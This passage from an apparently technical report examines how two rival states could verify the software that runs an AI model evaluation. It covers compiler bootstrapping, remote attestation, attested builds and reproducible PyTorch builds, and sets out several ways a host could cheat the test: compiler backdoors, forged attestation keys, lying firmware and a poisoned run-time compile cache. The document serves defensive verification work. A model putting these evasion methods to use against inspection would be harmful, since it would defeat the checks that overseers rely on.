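Guix's chain starts from a 357-byte seed, but it also needs a 25 MiB binary of Guile, another version of Scheme, to run the first build steps. A corrupted Guile could alter the files as it built them. GNU Guix acknowledged this in the announcement and described plans to reduce the dependence. The binary was still part of the chain in February 2026, when a user packed it into a 4.7 MB image, according to GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026). For A's purposes, live-bootstrap is the better starting point because it doesn't need this binary.

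The kernel could also tamper with the build. Guix builds its software on a Linux kernel that somebody has already compiled. By default, live-bootstrap instead starts the computer with builder-hex0, a tiny kernel written in hex0. Builder-hex0 runs the build as far as TinyCC, which compiles Fiwix, a kernel similar to Linux but much simpler. Fiwix then runs the build until the computer can compile Linux 4.14 and switch to it. Four of the drivers in the Linux source contain ready-made binary code, so live-bootstrap removes that code before compiling Linux.

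Nobody can yet start the process without another computer, because someone has to download the source code and write it to a disk in the right format. The live-bootstrap project calls this an unsolved problem. A corrupted computer could change the source code before writing it to the disk. A can reduce this risk by preparing the disk on several unrelated machines and comparing the results.

Source packages also contain generated files. Many C programs come with a long configuration script that another program generated, or with a parser (code that analyses the structure of text) made by a tool such as Bison. These files are text, but they are almost as hard to read as a binary. The live-bootstrap project doesn't accept them as source, and criticises Guix for using them in many packages. It deletes and regenerates them, which explains much of the chain's length. To build Bison, for example,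 it starts with a handwritten parser, uses this to build a limited Bison, and then uses the limited Bison to build the full one. The xz attack is a good reason to be this strict, since Malka and colleagues note that the build machinery in the official packages activated the backdoor.

Bootstrapping also gives A a lot of source code to review in place of a binary it can't read. The first programs in the chain are short and come from a small community, so A should review them completely. Most of the later code is old and widely used. A can compare an old release of Perl, for example, with copies that universities have kept since the 1990s. A match would show that B hasn't altered it for this agreement. It wouldn't rule out a backdoor that was there from the beginning, but whoever wrote one would have had to foresee how people would use Perl decades later.

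The computer's processor and firmware could still be compromised. A could run the chain on several old computers bought second-hand at random and compare the results, since B is very unlikely to have tampered with all of them.

### Compilers that need their own earlier versions

A bootstrapped GCC doesn't directly help with compilers that aren't written in C or C++. The usual solution is to find an old version of the compiler, or an abandoned alternative, that can be built without an existing binary of itself, and then use it to build successively newer versions.

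Rust's compiler, rustc, is itself written in Rust. According to Courant and colleagues, David Tolnay avoided this circularity in 2019 by using mrustc, a Rust compiler written in C++. As of early 2022, mrustc could build rustc 1.39, which could build 1.40, and so on up to 1.56. Each version took about three hours to build on a good machine, so the whole series took one or two days. Rust's developers release a new version every six weeks, and each release adds a step unless mrustc's author updates mrustc to start from a later version.

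Java is harder because its compiler and standard library are written in Java, and the compiler needs the library to run. No maintained version can be built without an existing copy of Java. Zakaria (2026), in *Nix finally has a source-bootstrapped OpenJDK*, describes Guix's solution, which he made available to Nix users. It starts with Jikes, a long-abandoned Java compiler written in C++, and goes through nineteen complete builds of the Java development kit to reach OpenJDK 25. The standard Nix package starts from a 135 MB prebuilt kit instead. Zakaria counted the build steps that exist only because of this choice of starting point, and found 2 in the standard package and 876 in the bootstrapped one. The longer chain includes the Rust compiler because an old version of Java needs a graphics library, which needs another library that needs a Rust tool.

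When Courant and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody had bootstrapped GHC, the main Haskell compiler. In the most elaborate attempt, Ricardo Wurmus got an old Haskell compiler running, but it did not support many of the features that GHC's source code uses.

Courant and colleagues prefer to write a simple new implementation rather than revive old software. They did this for OCaml, a language used mainly by researchers and in finance. They wrote an interpreter for OCaml in a small subset of the language, then a compiler for that subset in Scheme. Running the OCaml compiler through this interpreter was about 27,500 times slower than running it normally, but they needed to do it only once. The whole chain ran in less than four hours, and the final design took about two months of one person's time. A state could fund many such projects, although a language with a more complicated type system than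 OCaml's would take longer.

A and B don't need all of these languages to test AI models:

| Language | Where the evaluation stack needs it | State of bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | Linux, the Python interpreter, much of PyTorch | Done, up to GCC 13.1 in live-bootstrap |
| Python | Inspect, vLLM, PyTorch | Done, through eight versions up to 3.11.1 |
| Rust | Some Python packages, such as the core of pydantic (used by Inspect) and tokenizers (used by vLLM) | Done, but slow |
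| Java | Not for PyTorch; Google's rival framework JAX uses Bazel, a build tool written in Java | Done, with 876 extra steps |
| Haskell | None of the layers described earlier | Not done as of 2022 |

The two states can avoid the compilers that are hardest to build from a small seed if they choose their software carefully. Rust's is the hardest they are likely to need. They could avoid it by dropping a few packages, but rewriting those packages would probably take more work than letting a computer run for a few days to build the compiler.

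### A computer that can rebuild its own processor design

All of this software still runs on a processor that somebody else designed and made. *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down* (Somlo, 2023) extends the idea to the processor's design. Somlo, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, did the work with US Department of Defense funding.

His computer uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after buying it. Engineers describe the circuits they want in source code, and a compiler turns this into a file called a bitstream. When the owner loads the bitstream, the chip behaves like the processor the source describes. A corrupted version of this compiler could add a backdoor to the processor, just as Thompson's compiler added one to the login program.

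Somlo built a processor this way and ran Fedora Linux on it. The computer can run the circuit compiler and produce a new bitstream for its own chip, using only open-source tools. It has 512 MB of memory and a 50 MHz processor, which runs at about a sixtieth of the speed of an ordinary 3 GHz one.

This makes sabotage by the chip's manufacturer harder, because the manufacturer of an FPGA doesn't know which part of the chip will do what. The manufacturer of an ordinary processor does know, so it can add a backdoor in the right place. A could make sabotage harder still by choosing the FPGA's layout at random and keeping it secret. But a backdoor in the silicon remains possible, and Somlo puts the physical chip outside the scope of his work.

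A system that can rebuild itself isn't necessarily trustworthy, since Thompson's corrupted compiler could do that too. Somlo presents diverse double-compiling as the remedy. His demonstration started from a ready-made Fedora image rather than a seed that anyone could read. It used a RISC-V processor, while Guix's full-source chain ran only on Intel-type processors in 2023. As far as the published work shows, nobody has yet joined Guix's chain to Somlo's system to form one path from a readable seed to a processor design.

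A and B could use such a computer for small jobs, such as calculating hashes or checking the seed. It can't replace the machines that run the model. The open-source tools didn't support larger FPGAs in 2023, and even the largest would be far too slow for a frontier model.

### Why two states might want both methods

Diverse double-compiling tests a compiler that somebody has supplied, whereas bootstrapping produces a new one. They also rest on different assumptions:

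| | Diverse double-compiling | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| What A gets | Evidence that a supplied compiler matches its source | A compiler that A has built from source |
| What A has to trust | The second compiler, for one task | The seed and the source of every program in the chain |
| Must the compiler be deterministic? | Yes, or an honest binary may fail | No, but otherwise A and B can't compare results |
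| Main cost | Finding a suitable second compiler and explaining mismatches | Reviewing and maintaining a long chain of old software |

Both methods also need a computer that runs the build honestly.

Bootstrapping and diverse double-compiling work well together because a bootstrapped compiler can serve as the second compiler. Courant and colleagues used their OCaml chain this way to test OCaml 4.07, and they reproduced exactly the binary that OCaml's developers distribute. In one respect this was a stronger demonstration than Wheeler's test of GCC, because Wheeler had built the suspect binary himself.

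Bootstrapping also helps with languages that have only one complete compiler, where testers may have to use an older version of that compiler as the second one. If A has bootstrapped the older version, the test is much stronger, because A built it without using an unexamined compiler. For example, A could bootstrap an old rustc through mrustc and use it to test the rustc binary that B supplied.

If A and B can both bootstrap GCC and get the same file, they could use that file instead of B's binary. But both states would then be relying on programs by the same few volunteers at the bottom of the chain.

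A can guard against this by also applying diverse double-compiling to the bootstrapped GCC, with an unrelated second compiler that B doesn't know about. If the files match, any hidden code would have to be in GCC's source, or in both the bootstrapping chain and the second compiler.

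## Showing that the program running is the one that was checked

Even if A has rebuilt every file of the evaluation software and B's copies all match, B could load different files on the day of the test. A's inspectors can't rule this out by asking B's computer to hash the program it is running, because a corrupted operating system could display the hash they expect. They need a record that B's software can't rewrite. Measured boot creates such a record while the computer starts, and remote attestation sends it to A, signed by the processor.

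### Measured boot and remote attestation

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware runs first and loads the kernel, which then starts the other programs. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and the processor combines the hashes into a single value called the measurement. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, a paper about their company's build software, give this rule, where the plus sign joins two values end to end:

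new measurement = hash(old measurement + hash of the next component)

Software can add to the measurement but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. Suppose B keeps all the agreed files and changes only the kernel's start-up settings. With invented hashes, the measurement might develop like this:

| After loading | A's calculation | B's machine |
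|---|---|---|
| Firmware | `c402` | `c402` |
| Kernel | `5e9a` | `5e9a` |
| Kernel settings | `a316` | `f07d` |
| Evaluation software | `3d58` | `92b1` |

The changed settings affect every later measurement, so the last values differ even though B's machine has loaded the right evaluation software. The settings matter because they can turn off a security feature or start a different program without changing the kernel's file.

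To get a signed copy of the measurement, A requests a remote attestation:

1. A sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
2. The processor writes a report containing the measurement, the random number and details such as its firmware version. It signs the report with a private key that should never leave the chip.
3. A uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
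4. A looks for its random number, since without it B could present an old report, and compares the measurement with the value calculated from its own rebuild.

If all this matches, the machine loaded the approved files. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attestable Builds* that on current hardware the guarantee stops once the machine has started. An attacker who exploits a bug after that can change the program in memory without changing the measurement. The measurement also leaves out any code that the evaluation software downloads or compiles while it runs. Intel's TDX has four extra registers to which running software can add hashes, but A then has to trust that software to record everything it loads. A and B would do better to put every file they can into the image that the machine starts from, and to disconnect the machine from the internet.

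### What the measurement means without a rebuild

The measurement `3d58` is useful to A only if A can calculate it independently. Otherwise B could publish harmless source code, compile a different program and announce that program's measurement. Every attestation would have a valid signature and show the announced measurement, but A would have to trust B that the measurement came from the published source.

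Most users of protected hardware are in this position. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of software that runs in trusted execution environments, the protected parts of processors. The deployments came from a public list of projects for SGX, an older Intel technology, and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces, excluding abandoned projects. For each one, they looked for the source code and either a published measurement or an official binary from which they could calculate one. They then tried to build the software and reproduce the measurement.

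Only 27 of the 115 in the sample offered both source code and a reference measurement. The researchers could compile 25 of these, and seven produced the right measurement using only the public instructions. Three more did so after the developers supplied missing information, bringing the total to ten, or 8.7% of the sample.

The missing information was sometimes trivial. For Microsoft's CCF, the researchers needed the name of the folder where the official build had run. The documentation for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in protected hardware, listed Ubuntu 22.04 as the platform, but the official measurement came from a build on Debian 11. Two other projects generated a new security certificate during each build and included it in the measured files, so no two builds could match. The researchers never learned what caused 11 of the 17 failures because the developers didn't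 reply.

Secret Network, a blockchain platform, shows what users lose. It promises that its contracts are private by default, and anyone can read its source. But the official SGX version contains a signature made with a key that the developers keep to themselves. Users therefore can't confirm that the program handling their data came from the source they read, and have to trust the developers after all. (A newer version for AMD processors is reproducible.)

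Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX projects. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority, and eight gave it little or no priority. Seven at first thought the word meant that others could repeat a project's results, as in science. One said that companies know about the problem "but they don't care about this" and won't spend staff time on it. The developer who prioritized it, whose team blocks any release that fails the check, said that customers are keen until they learn what checking involves, and then settle for a ticked box.

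A and B's odds should be better than one in eleven, because most of the failures came from developers who hadn't published the source or a reference, and A and B can make both a condition of using the software. Where a test was possible, 37% passed. The researchers found no technical obstacle inherently hard to overcome, and one project had fixed its build with five or six weeks of one employee's time. Newer processors require reproducing an entire protected virtual machine, which one interviewee thought was practically impossible, but the researchers managed it without help for four of the 15 deployments on AMD's version of that technology.

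Some build tools may also help. Nix, Bazel and Yocto make developers specify a build's inputs exactly. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used one of these tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. Developers who already care about reproducibility probably choose such tools more often, so the tools may explain only part of the difference.

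### Attested builds

Some software is very hard to build reproducibly, and some companies won't let outsiders build theirs at all. An attested build is another way to link source and binary. The build runs inside protected hardware, which signs a statement that a particular build system received this source and produced that binary. A can check the statement instead of repeating the build.

In the design by Hugenroth and colleagues, at Cambridge and Linz, the hardware starts a fresh virtual machine from a public image and measures the image. A small supervising program in the machine opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for the build. The sandbox downloads the source code and sends its hash to the supervisor before any of the project's own instructions run. After the build, the sandbox sends the hash of the binary. The hardware signs the image's measurement together with both hashes, and the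 signed statement goes into a public transparency log.

The sandbox is needed because build scripts can execute any command. Without it, a malicious script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of a harmless version. The supervisor prevents this by accepting a source hash only once, at the beginning.

The researchers tested a prototype on Amazon's Nitro hardware with eleven programs, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five packages that Debian had been unable to make reproducible. The protected machine took about 42 seconds to start. Building all eleven programs in it took 1 hour 34 minutes, 14% longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes they needed outside it. A stricter sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes. Even this longer build time would matter little to two states that might spend months negotiating over a test.

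Kettle, which Arko and Asad developed at Confidential.ai, records more about the build. It lists the source version, every package the build depends on, the compiler and other tools, and the resulting files, each with its hash. It then hashes the whole list and places this hash in the attestation report, so the processor's signature covers the list as well. A could use the list to see exactly which compiler B had used and test that compiler separately.

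Kettle's build image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source and work out which measurement to expect. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend this for the first image but leave it for later work. However, Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox to protect its records from the build scripts, and Arko and Asad plan to add one. They give no figures for Kettle's speed.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom or what A has to trust |
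|---|---|---|
| A's own rebuild | A's toolchain makes B's file from the reviewed source | A's computer and toolchain |
| Cambridge prototype | A known build system received this source and produced this file | Amazon's hardware, the public log and the toolchain in the image |
| Kettle | The same, with a list of the packages and tools used | AMD or Intel, the listed toolchain, and anyone who can physically reach the machine |

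Attested builds would make an attack like the one on SolarWinds much harder, since intruders on the build server couldn't get into the protected machine. Attestation doesn't help against a trusting-trust attack, because the hardware would accurately certify whatever a corrupt compiler in the image produced. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore want the first image to come from a reproducible build that starts from as little existing code as possible, so A would still need bootstrapping.

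A smaller weakness is that Kettle identifies source code using Git, the standard system for storing source, which usually relies on an old hash called SHA-1. Researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a state might prepare one version of the source for the reviewers and another for the build. Kettle makes this harder by recording two linked hashes, and Arko and Asad suggest hashing every file with a stronger method. A and B should insist on the stronger method from the start.

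### When one side controls the chip's maker

Every attestation depends on the manufacturer's certificate, which shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor. AMD, Intel and Amazon are all American companies. A government that can give such a company secret orders could have it certify a key held outside any processor. With such a key, B could run any program and sign a report containing the measurement A expected and A's latest random number. Every check would pass, and A could not detect the forgery from the report alone.

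B, as the host, also has physical possession of the machine. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection of such processors, in some cases by physically tampering with the machine. Manufacturers generally respond with firmware updates, but the protection is largely not designed to withstand invasive physical attacks. Arko and Asad exclude these attacks from the threats that Kettle addresses, although A has to worry about them.

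Hugenroth and colleagues are more optimistic about flaws in the hardware. Each attestation includes the firmware version, so once a flaw becomes known, users can reject everything built on the vulnerable version and rebuild it. They add that an attacker has to interfere while the build is running, which limits the opportunities. Neither point reassures A much, because B would keep any flaw it discovered secret and can interfere with its own machines whenever it wants.

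For builds, they propose a better answer, which is to run the same reproducible build on protected hardware from several manufacturers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If the resulting files are identical, users need to trust only one of the three manufacturers, and they don't have to decide which. Two rivals could adapt this by using one processor from each side. But the method requires a reproducible build, and if A and B have one, each can run it on its own ordinary computer without trusting anyone's attestation. The arrangement would be more useful to a third country that wants to rely on the result without running the build itself.

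Using two manufacturers for the test itself is harder. A and B could run the model on both sides' hardware and compare the answers, but different chips often round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference can change a word and then the rest of an answer. They would have to agree on how much difference to allow, and B could try to hide cheating within that margin.

A more promising arrangement is for A to supply hardware it trusts and for B to control the room where it runs. Using its own machines protects A against false results. B protects its model's weights physically, by cutting the network connection, shielding the room against radio signals, checking the few numbers that leave the room and keeping the storage devices afterwards. Neither state then has to rely on a manufacturer that answers to the other, though B has to be very thorough.

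On a larger scale, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes that states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres. They would also set up a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run computations without revealing private data. Simple devices are easier to inspect than a modern AI chip, but somebody would have to design, build and check them first.

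### Firmware that misreports itself

Measured boot works only if the first stage is trustworthy, because nothing runs before it that could hash it. A malicious first stage can record the hash of the approved firmware instead of its own. Network cards, storage drives and other devices that run their own firmware have the same problem. A computer usually checks a device's firmware version by querying the device. The firmware itself handles every query, so corrupted firmware can return the approved version number or even a complete copy of the approved file, and further queries won't expose it.

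A's inspectors could avoid this problem by reading the stored firmware directly from the hardware. Firmware is often kept in a separate memory chip on the circuit board. The inspectors could switch off the machine, connect their own reader to that chip, copy its contents and compare the hash with the agreed one. Because the firmware isn't running, it can't falsify the copy.

Comparing a device's firmware with the manufacturer's official file also has limits. Some firmware is stored inside the processor, where an external reader can't reach it. A specially made memory chip could also give inspectors one set of contents and the device another. Above all, a match shows only that B has installed the official file. If the manufacturer won't disclose the source code, A still doesn't know what the file does.

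Replacing the firmware with a version that both states can check would usually require the manufacturer's cooperation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that chips with secure boot, which start only software with an approved signature, accept only signed firmware updates. Auditors may also find it hard to verify that firmware on a proprietary chip works as intended. This complicates proposals that rely on firmware to enforce an agreement. For example, Scher and Thiergart list a mechanism in which firmware would prevent training runs on more than 16 GPUs. Inspectors would need to know that the chip was running that firmware before they could rely on the limit.

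Open-source firmware would reduce the problem, because A could rebuild it and calculate the expected hash. In their 2026 FOSDEM talk, *Open source firmware for high assurance confidential infrastructure*, Żygowski and Król described combining an AMD server board with coreboot and OpenSIL, open-source projects that start the machine and set up the processor. They had homes and small businesses in mind, but two states could use the same approach, although the processor that signs the attestation would still come from AMD.

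### Loading the software by hand

A and B could also do much of this without attestation. After their builds match, they could write the software to several write-once discs and each keep some under seal. On the day of the test, each state would check the hash of a disc on its own computer. A would then choose one of B's servers by rolling dice, and both teams would watch as technicians removed its storage drives, disconnected it from the network and started it from the disc.

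The random choice makes it risky for B to tamper with only some of its machines. Suppose B has altered 20 of 200 servers. A has a 10% chance of picking one of them for the test. If A may also take ten servers away and examine them, the chance that at least one is altered is about two in three. If B altered all 200, the test would be certain to run on an altered server, but every server A examined would contain evidence of the tampering.

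This calculation assumes that A's experts can recognise an altered machine by examining it. MIRI also lists checking chips for tampering as a task for inspectors who visit data centres. A could make this easier by buying identical servers elsewhere for comparison, preferably without the seller knowing who they were for. But if the manufacturer put the same backdoor into every machine it sold, the comparison would not reveal it.

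Loading by hand is slow, and it covers only the session that the inspectors attend. Attestation can run every few minutes for months, so it is better suited to continuous monitoring. For an occasional test of an important model, though, a few days of inspectors' time is justified, and two governments can understand a sealed disc and a pair of dice more easily than a chain of certificates. The governments could also use both methods, so that B would have to defeat the inspectors as well as the processor.

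Even then, the chosen server's firmware has to read the disc. It could ignore the disc and load a hidden program instead, or change the evaluation software after loading it. A's inspectors should therefore read out the firmware before the machine starts, and again after the test in case B has changed it in between.

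## Rebuilding machine-learning frameworks from source

Attestation and sealed discs are useful only if A and B have first matched the software to its source. This is hardest for the programs that compute the model's answers, which in this example are PyTorch, a general machine-learning framework, and vLLM, an inference engine (a program that runs a finished model and handles many requests at once). Volunteers have rebuilt PyTorch from source and got bit-for-bit identical files, but the published matches are for versions that don't use a GPU.

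### What the official package contains

Most people install PyTorch from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public website where developers upload finished packages. The usual format is a wheel, an archive of ready-to-install files.

PyTorch is mostly C++, although it is listed on a site for Python software. LWN's *Courtès: What's in a package* quotes Ludovic Courtès, a Guix developer, who was surprised to find that PyTorch's Python setup script leaves most of the build to CMake, a tool for building C++ programs. He also found that PyTorch's source included copies of at least 41 other projects, some of them large. In a 2021 Guix build without GPU support, one compiled library took up 165 MiB.

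The GPU version adds machine code for several generations of GPU and needs NVIDIA's closed-source mathematical libraries. Chainguard, which sells its own builds of open-source software, explains in *This Shit is Hard* that PyTorch's developers leave these libraries out of their wheel and list them as separate packages to install, in the exact versions they used for building and testing. A and B can easily check that they have the same copies of the libraries, but they can't rebuild them.

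vLLM runs on top of PyTorch and adds compiled GPU code of its own. Each release requires one exact version of PyTorch, so A and B have to settle on that first. vLLM's build also normally downloads more source code, including NVIDIA's CUTLASS library. A and B would need to review that code as well.

### Why outsiders often can't repeat a build

To check the official wheel, A has to find out which source version, tools and commands PyTorch's developers used to build it. Someone who already knows these details may be able to repeat the build exactly, but an outsider with only the published file can't. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, therefore distinguish reproducible packages from verifiable ones, for which an outsider can start from the published file, recover enough information about how it was made, and rebuild an equivalent copy. Debian and Nix keep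 this information because they build their own packages, but PyPI receives finished files and has no complete record of how developers built them.

The study, from August 2026, measured how often an outsider could reproduce a published package from its source. It covered the newest versions, as of May 2026, of 34,005 packages from the registries PyPI (Python), npm (JavaScript), Crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby). The researchers' software searched for each package's matching source, worked out which tools to install, ran the standard build commands and compared the result with the published file.

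It accepted three kinds of match. The files could be identical, or they could be archives with identical contents but different dates or similar details. It also accepted packages that differed only in items on a fixed list, which the researchers considered non-executable. These are the results for packages that had no signed record of their origin:

| Site | Rebuilds completed | Matches among completed rebuilds | Matches among all packages tried |
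|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column multiplies the other two. The true rates for whole sites are probably lower, because the researchers left out packages with no link to public source code, and these made up 15% to 42% of each site. But a patient engineer could match some packages that the automatic method missed.

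Reproducing someone else's build was much harder than repeating one's own, and unpredictable builds explain little of the difficulty. When the software built the same package twice, the results were byte-identical in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the site.

The researchers looked for the causes in 134 packages and identified 185 causes. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, the developers of the tidesurf package had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python-like code into C, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and got different C files. In 38 cases the developers' automated release process had changed the source before building, and in 28 it had generated extra files. An AI coding agent did most of this analysis. It tested each suspected cause by correcting it and rebuilding, but Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that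 it may have misjudged some causes.

The researchers reran the developers' own release process for 210 packages from Crates.io and npm, and this improved the outcome for only five.

On PyPI, rebuilds matched the published package much more often when it had a signed record of origin, but most of the difference came from the developers' better habits rather than the records themselves. Even when the rebuilding software ignored the records, it did 39.9 percentage points better on these packages than on the rest. Using the record instead of guessing the source version added only 3.6 points.

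Python wheels with compiled code, like PyTorch's, matched far less often when rebuilt than wheels with only Python files, because compiled output depends on the compiler, its settings and the platform.

Even some of the matches would be too lenient for A. Solarin and colleagues allowed differences in `_version.py`, a generated file that normally contains Python code. If A ignored differences in that file, B could hide instructions there. The researchers don't claim that every difference they allow is harmless.

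Brett Cannon, who helps develop Python, points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026) that neither wheels nor Python's source packages record which source code they came from. A wheel has room for a list of the tools that built it, but a source package doesn't. He thinks build tools could fill in these lists automatically, without extra work for developers. Companies that already rebuild packages could then report their matches to PyPI, which would show them to users.

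Cannon also warns that a corrupted build tool can add malicious code while packing the files, even if the package is written entirely in Python. This applies to Inspect, the test program in the example, but A can check for it fairly easily by unpacking the wheel and comparing its Python files with the ones its reviewers read.

For PyTorch, A and B can avoid the problem by not using the official wheel. They could list every source file, tool and setting, and each build PyTorch from that list. Comparing two builds made from the same instructions is much easier than reconstructing someone else's build. However, they would have to test their version themselves, whereas a great many people have already used the official one.

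### PyTorch in Guix, Debian and Nixpkgs

Volunteers who package PyTorch for Linux distributions have already done much of this work. The best-documented mismatch comes from Guix, which builds the same packages on two groups of servers. In September 2021, their copies of PyTorch 1.9.0 differed in one file, the 165 MiB library. Courtès (2021), in *nnpack is not reproducible*, reported that the comparison tool diffoscope took "forever" on this file, so he extracted the readable text from both copies and found that some labels were in a different order.

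The labels belonged to NNPACK, one of the libraries bundled with PyTorch. A program called PeachPy had generated part of NNPACK's code and numbered the labels as it went. Courtès first suspected that parallel tasks caused the changing order, then tried sorting one of PeachPy's lists, but that didn't work. Another contributor, Kyle Meyer, noticed that PeachPy kept the labels in a Python set, which has no fixed order. He replaced it with a dictionary, which keeps items in the order they were added. This two-line change came about five weeks after the first report and made NNPACK build identically each time. PyTorch had already become reproducible when Courtès moved NNPACK into a separate package.

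In 2024 David Elsing separated the remaining bundled libraries from Guix's PyTorch package. His recipe deletes PyTorch's whole folder of third-party code, along with files generated by other programs, so that Guix can build the libraries separately and regenerate the files. A and B need this strict policy after the xz attack, but it takes a lot of work to maintain. Courtès apologised for taking three months to merge the changes. *Update PyTorch to 2.5.1* (Elsing, 2025), a later update, took eleven patches, most of them for other packages.

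PyTorch also has a small bootstrapping problem, because some of its generated source files can only be made with a compiled copy of PyTorch. For version 2.7.0, Guix therefore starts with dummy versions of these files and corrects them after the first build. If A and B accepted the ready-made files instead, their reviewers would have to read generated code.

GPU support has mostly not been part of this effort. According to Guix's *python-pytorch* page in April 2025, the package didn't provide GPU support. The Guix community keeps a version for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for GPU programming, in a separate collection that allows closed software. In GNU Guix's chat logs from January 2025, a developer about to update PyTorch warned that the update might break the CUDA version "again".

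AMD's equivalent, ROCm, is largely open source, so A and B could rebuild much more of it. In *PyTorch with ROCm*, Elsing (2024) built PyTorch 2.2.1 from source with ROCm, and it seemed to work on his own GPU. He built it for only one type of GPU because some components took a great deal of time and memory even for one. To get it to compile, he borrowed a patch that he suspected relied on behaviour C++ doesn't guarantee. One component contained a modified copy of the LLVM compiler, and he couldn't tell at first glance how it differed from the other versions, so a reviewer would have to find out. A week later, Elsing agreed that the packages weren't ready for Guix's main collection.

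Debian has a similar split. It packages many of the bundled libraries separately, including oneDNN and XNNPACK, which do arithmetic on ordinary processors. Reproducible Builds' *pytorch* page records that Debian's PyTorch 2.6.0 passed the two-build test on Intel and AMD processors on 15 March 2025. But no package in Debian's main collection may depend on closed GPU software (Thakkar, 2025, *GSoC 2025 Report*), so this version can't use NVIDIA's libraries. Also in March 2025, Christian Bayle had partial success with a version for AMD GPUs and asked whether Debian should build it for a list of GPUs.

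Nixpkgs, the package collection for Nix, offers PyTorch with NVIDIA support, using NVIDIA's proprietary files. Users have to turn this support on consistently across packages. *On nixpkgs and the "AI" (follow-up to 2023 Nix Developer Dialogues)* gives the example of combining a CUDA version of PyTorch with torchvision, an image library, that Nix had built against the ordinary version of PyTorch, which might crash. A and B could mistake such a mismatch for sabotage, so their list should specify the GPU settings of every package.

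| Distribution | Published bit-for-bit match | GPU support |
|---|---|---|
| Guix | Version 1.9.0, without GPU support | Separate NVIDIA version; experimental AMD version |
| Debian | Version 2.6.0, without NVIDIA support | No NVIDIA support in the main collection; AMD version unfinished in March 2025 |
| Nixpkgs | None known for the GPU version | NVIDIA, with closed libraries |

The GPU version may still be reproducible. NVIDIA's compiler may well give the same output each time, and two governments could fix other causes of differences between builds, as the Guix developers did. But somebody still has to do the work and publish the result. The same is true of vLLM, for which no bit-for-bit comparison seems to be public. Even if the builds matched exactly, A would still have to trust NVIDIA's compiler and libraries.

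Computing time is a minor obstacle. According to a note in the Nix recipe edited in *python3Packages.torchvision* (Kiselyov and Jaeckel, 2021), the build took over two hours on two processor cores, or about 15 minutes on a large build machine. GPU versions can take much longer, but A and B can save time by building for only one type of GPU. Flox, which sells tools based on Nix, describes a build of PyTorch 2.9.1 limited to the GPU generation that includes NVIDIA's H100 and H200.

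### Machine code made during the test

Even if A and B rebuild PyTorch perfectly, it may run machine code that isn't in any of its files. Run-time compilation means making machine code on the computer while the program runs. PyTorch does this through a feature called `torch.compile`, which makes models faster:

1. PyTorch follows the model's Python code and records the operations it performs, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.
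2. It looks for operations that it can combine. For example, it can add two tables and replace the negative results with zero in one pass through memory instead of two.
3. It writes a small program for each combined operation. For GPUs it normally uses Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programs.
4. Triton's compiler translates the program into PTX, an intermediate language for NVIDIA GPUs.
5. NVIDIA's closed software turns the PTX into machine code for the particular GPU.
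6. PyTorch loads the machine code and saves a copy in a cache folder, so that it doesn't have to compile the same program again.

vLLM uses `torch.compile` by default. It also contains programs that its developers wrote directly in Triton, and some of these still need compiling if A and B turn `torch.compile` off.

A cannot check this new code directly from the hashes of the installed files. A corrupted Triton compiler could insert instructions that garble answers about virology, even if PyTorch, vLLM and the model's own code all match their sources. B could also put altered machine code in the cache folder without changing PyTorch or Triton, which would normally load the cached code without recompiling it. The folder should therefore be empty when the test starts, or its contents should be on the agreed list.

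Comparing the generated code afterwards isn't straightforward, because Triton can time several versions of a program and keep the fastest. Two uncompromised machines may end up with different versions because one was busier during the timing.

A and B could check the compiler. Triton's source is public and builds on LLVM, so they can review it, rebuild it and compare their copies. If the compiler is trustworthy and the code it compiles has been reviewed, A doesn't need to see every program it produces. This arrangement keeps vLLM at its normal speed and requires few changes to vLLM. However, it still depends on NVIDIA for the last translation, and it leaves a working compiler on the test machine, where hidden code in another program could use it.

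The alternative is to compile the model in advance with PyTorch's AOTInductor, which saves the result as a file. A and B could fix the choice of versions, produce the file separately, compare hashes and remove the compiler from the test machine. They would need a new file whenever they changed the type of GPU or the model's structure.

Advance compilation also forces B to reveal the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, which B may consider secret. The compiled code depends on that structure, so A can't reproduce the file without knowing it, though the file doesn't need to contain the weights. Checking the compiler instead doesn't fully avoid this, because vLLM needs Python code that describes the model, and A has to review that code too. In the Gemini pilot, Google withheld some of its code for running the model from the outside evaluators. A and B would have to negotiate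 what B reveals whichever method they choose.

Compiling in advance seems better for an occasional test, because the two states would know exactly which machine code was meant to run and the preparation would be manageable. Checking the compiler makes more sense for frequent tests of models that keep changing.

A reproducible build doesn't guarantee identical model outputs. Reproducible Builds (2025) describes a case where the same code produced completely different random numbers on different machines, even with a fixed seed.

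### A smaller framework for evaluation

PyTorch is so large partly because researchers use it to train models as well as run them. An evaluation needs only the second function, so A and B could leave out a good deal:

| Part | Does the evaluation need it? |
|---|---|
| Calculating how to adjust the weights, and making the adjustments | No, these are for training |
| Support for phones and other makers' GPUs | No |
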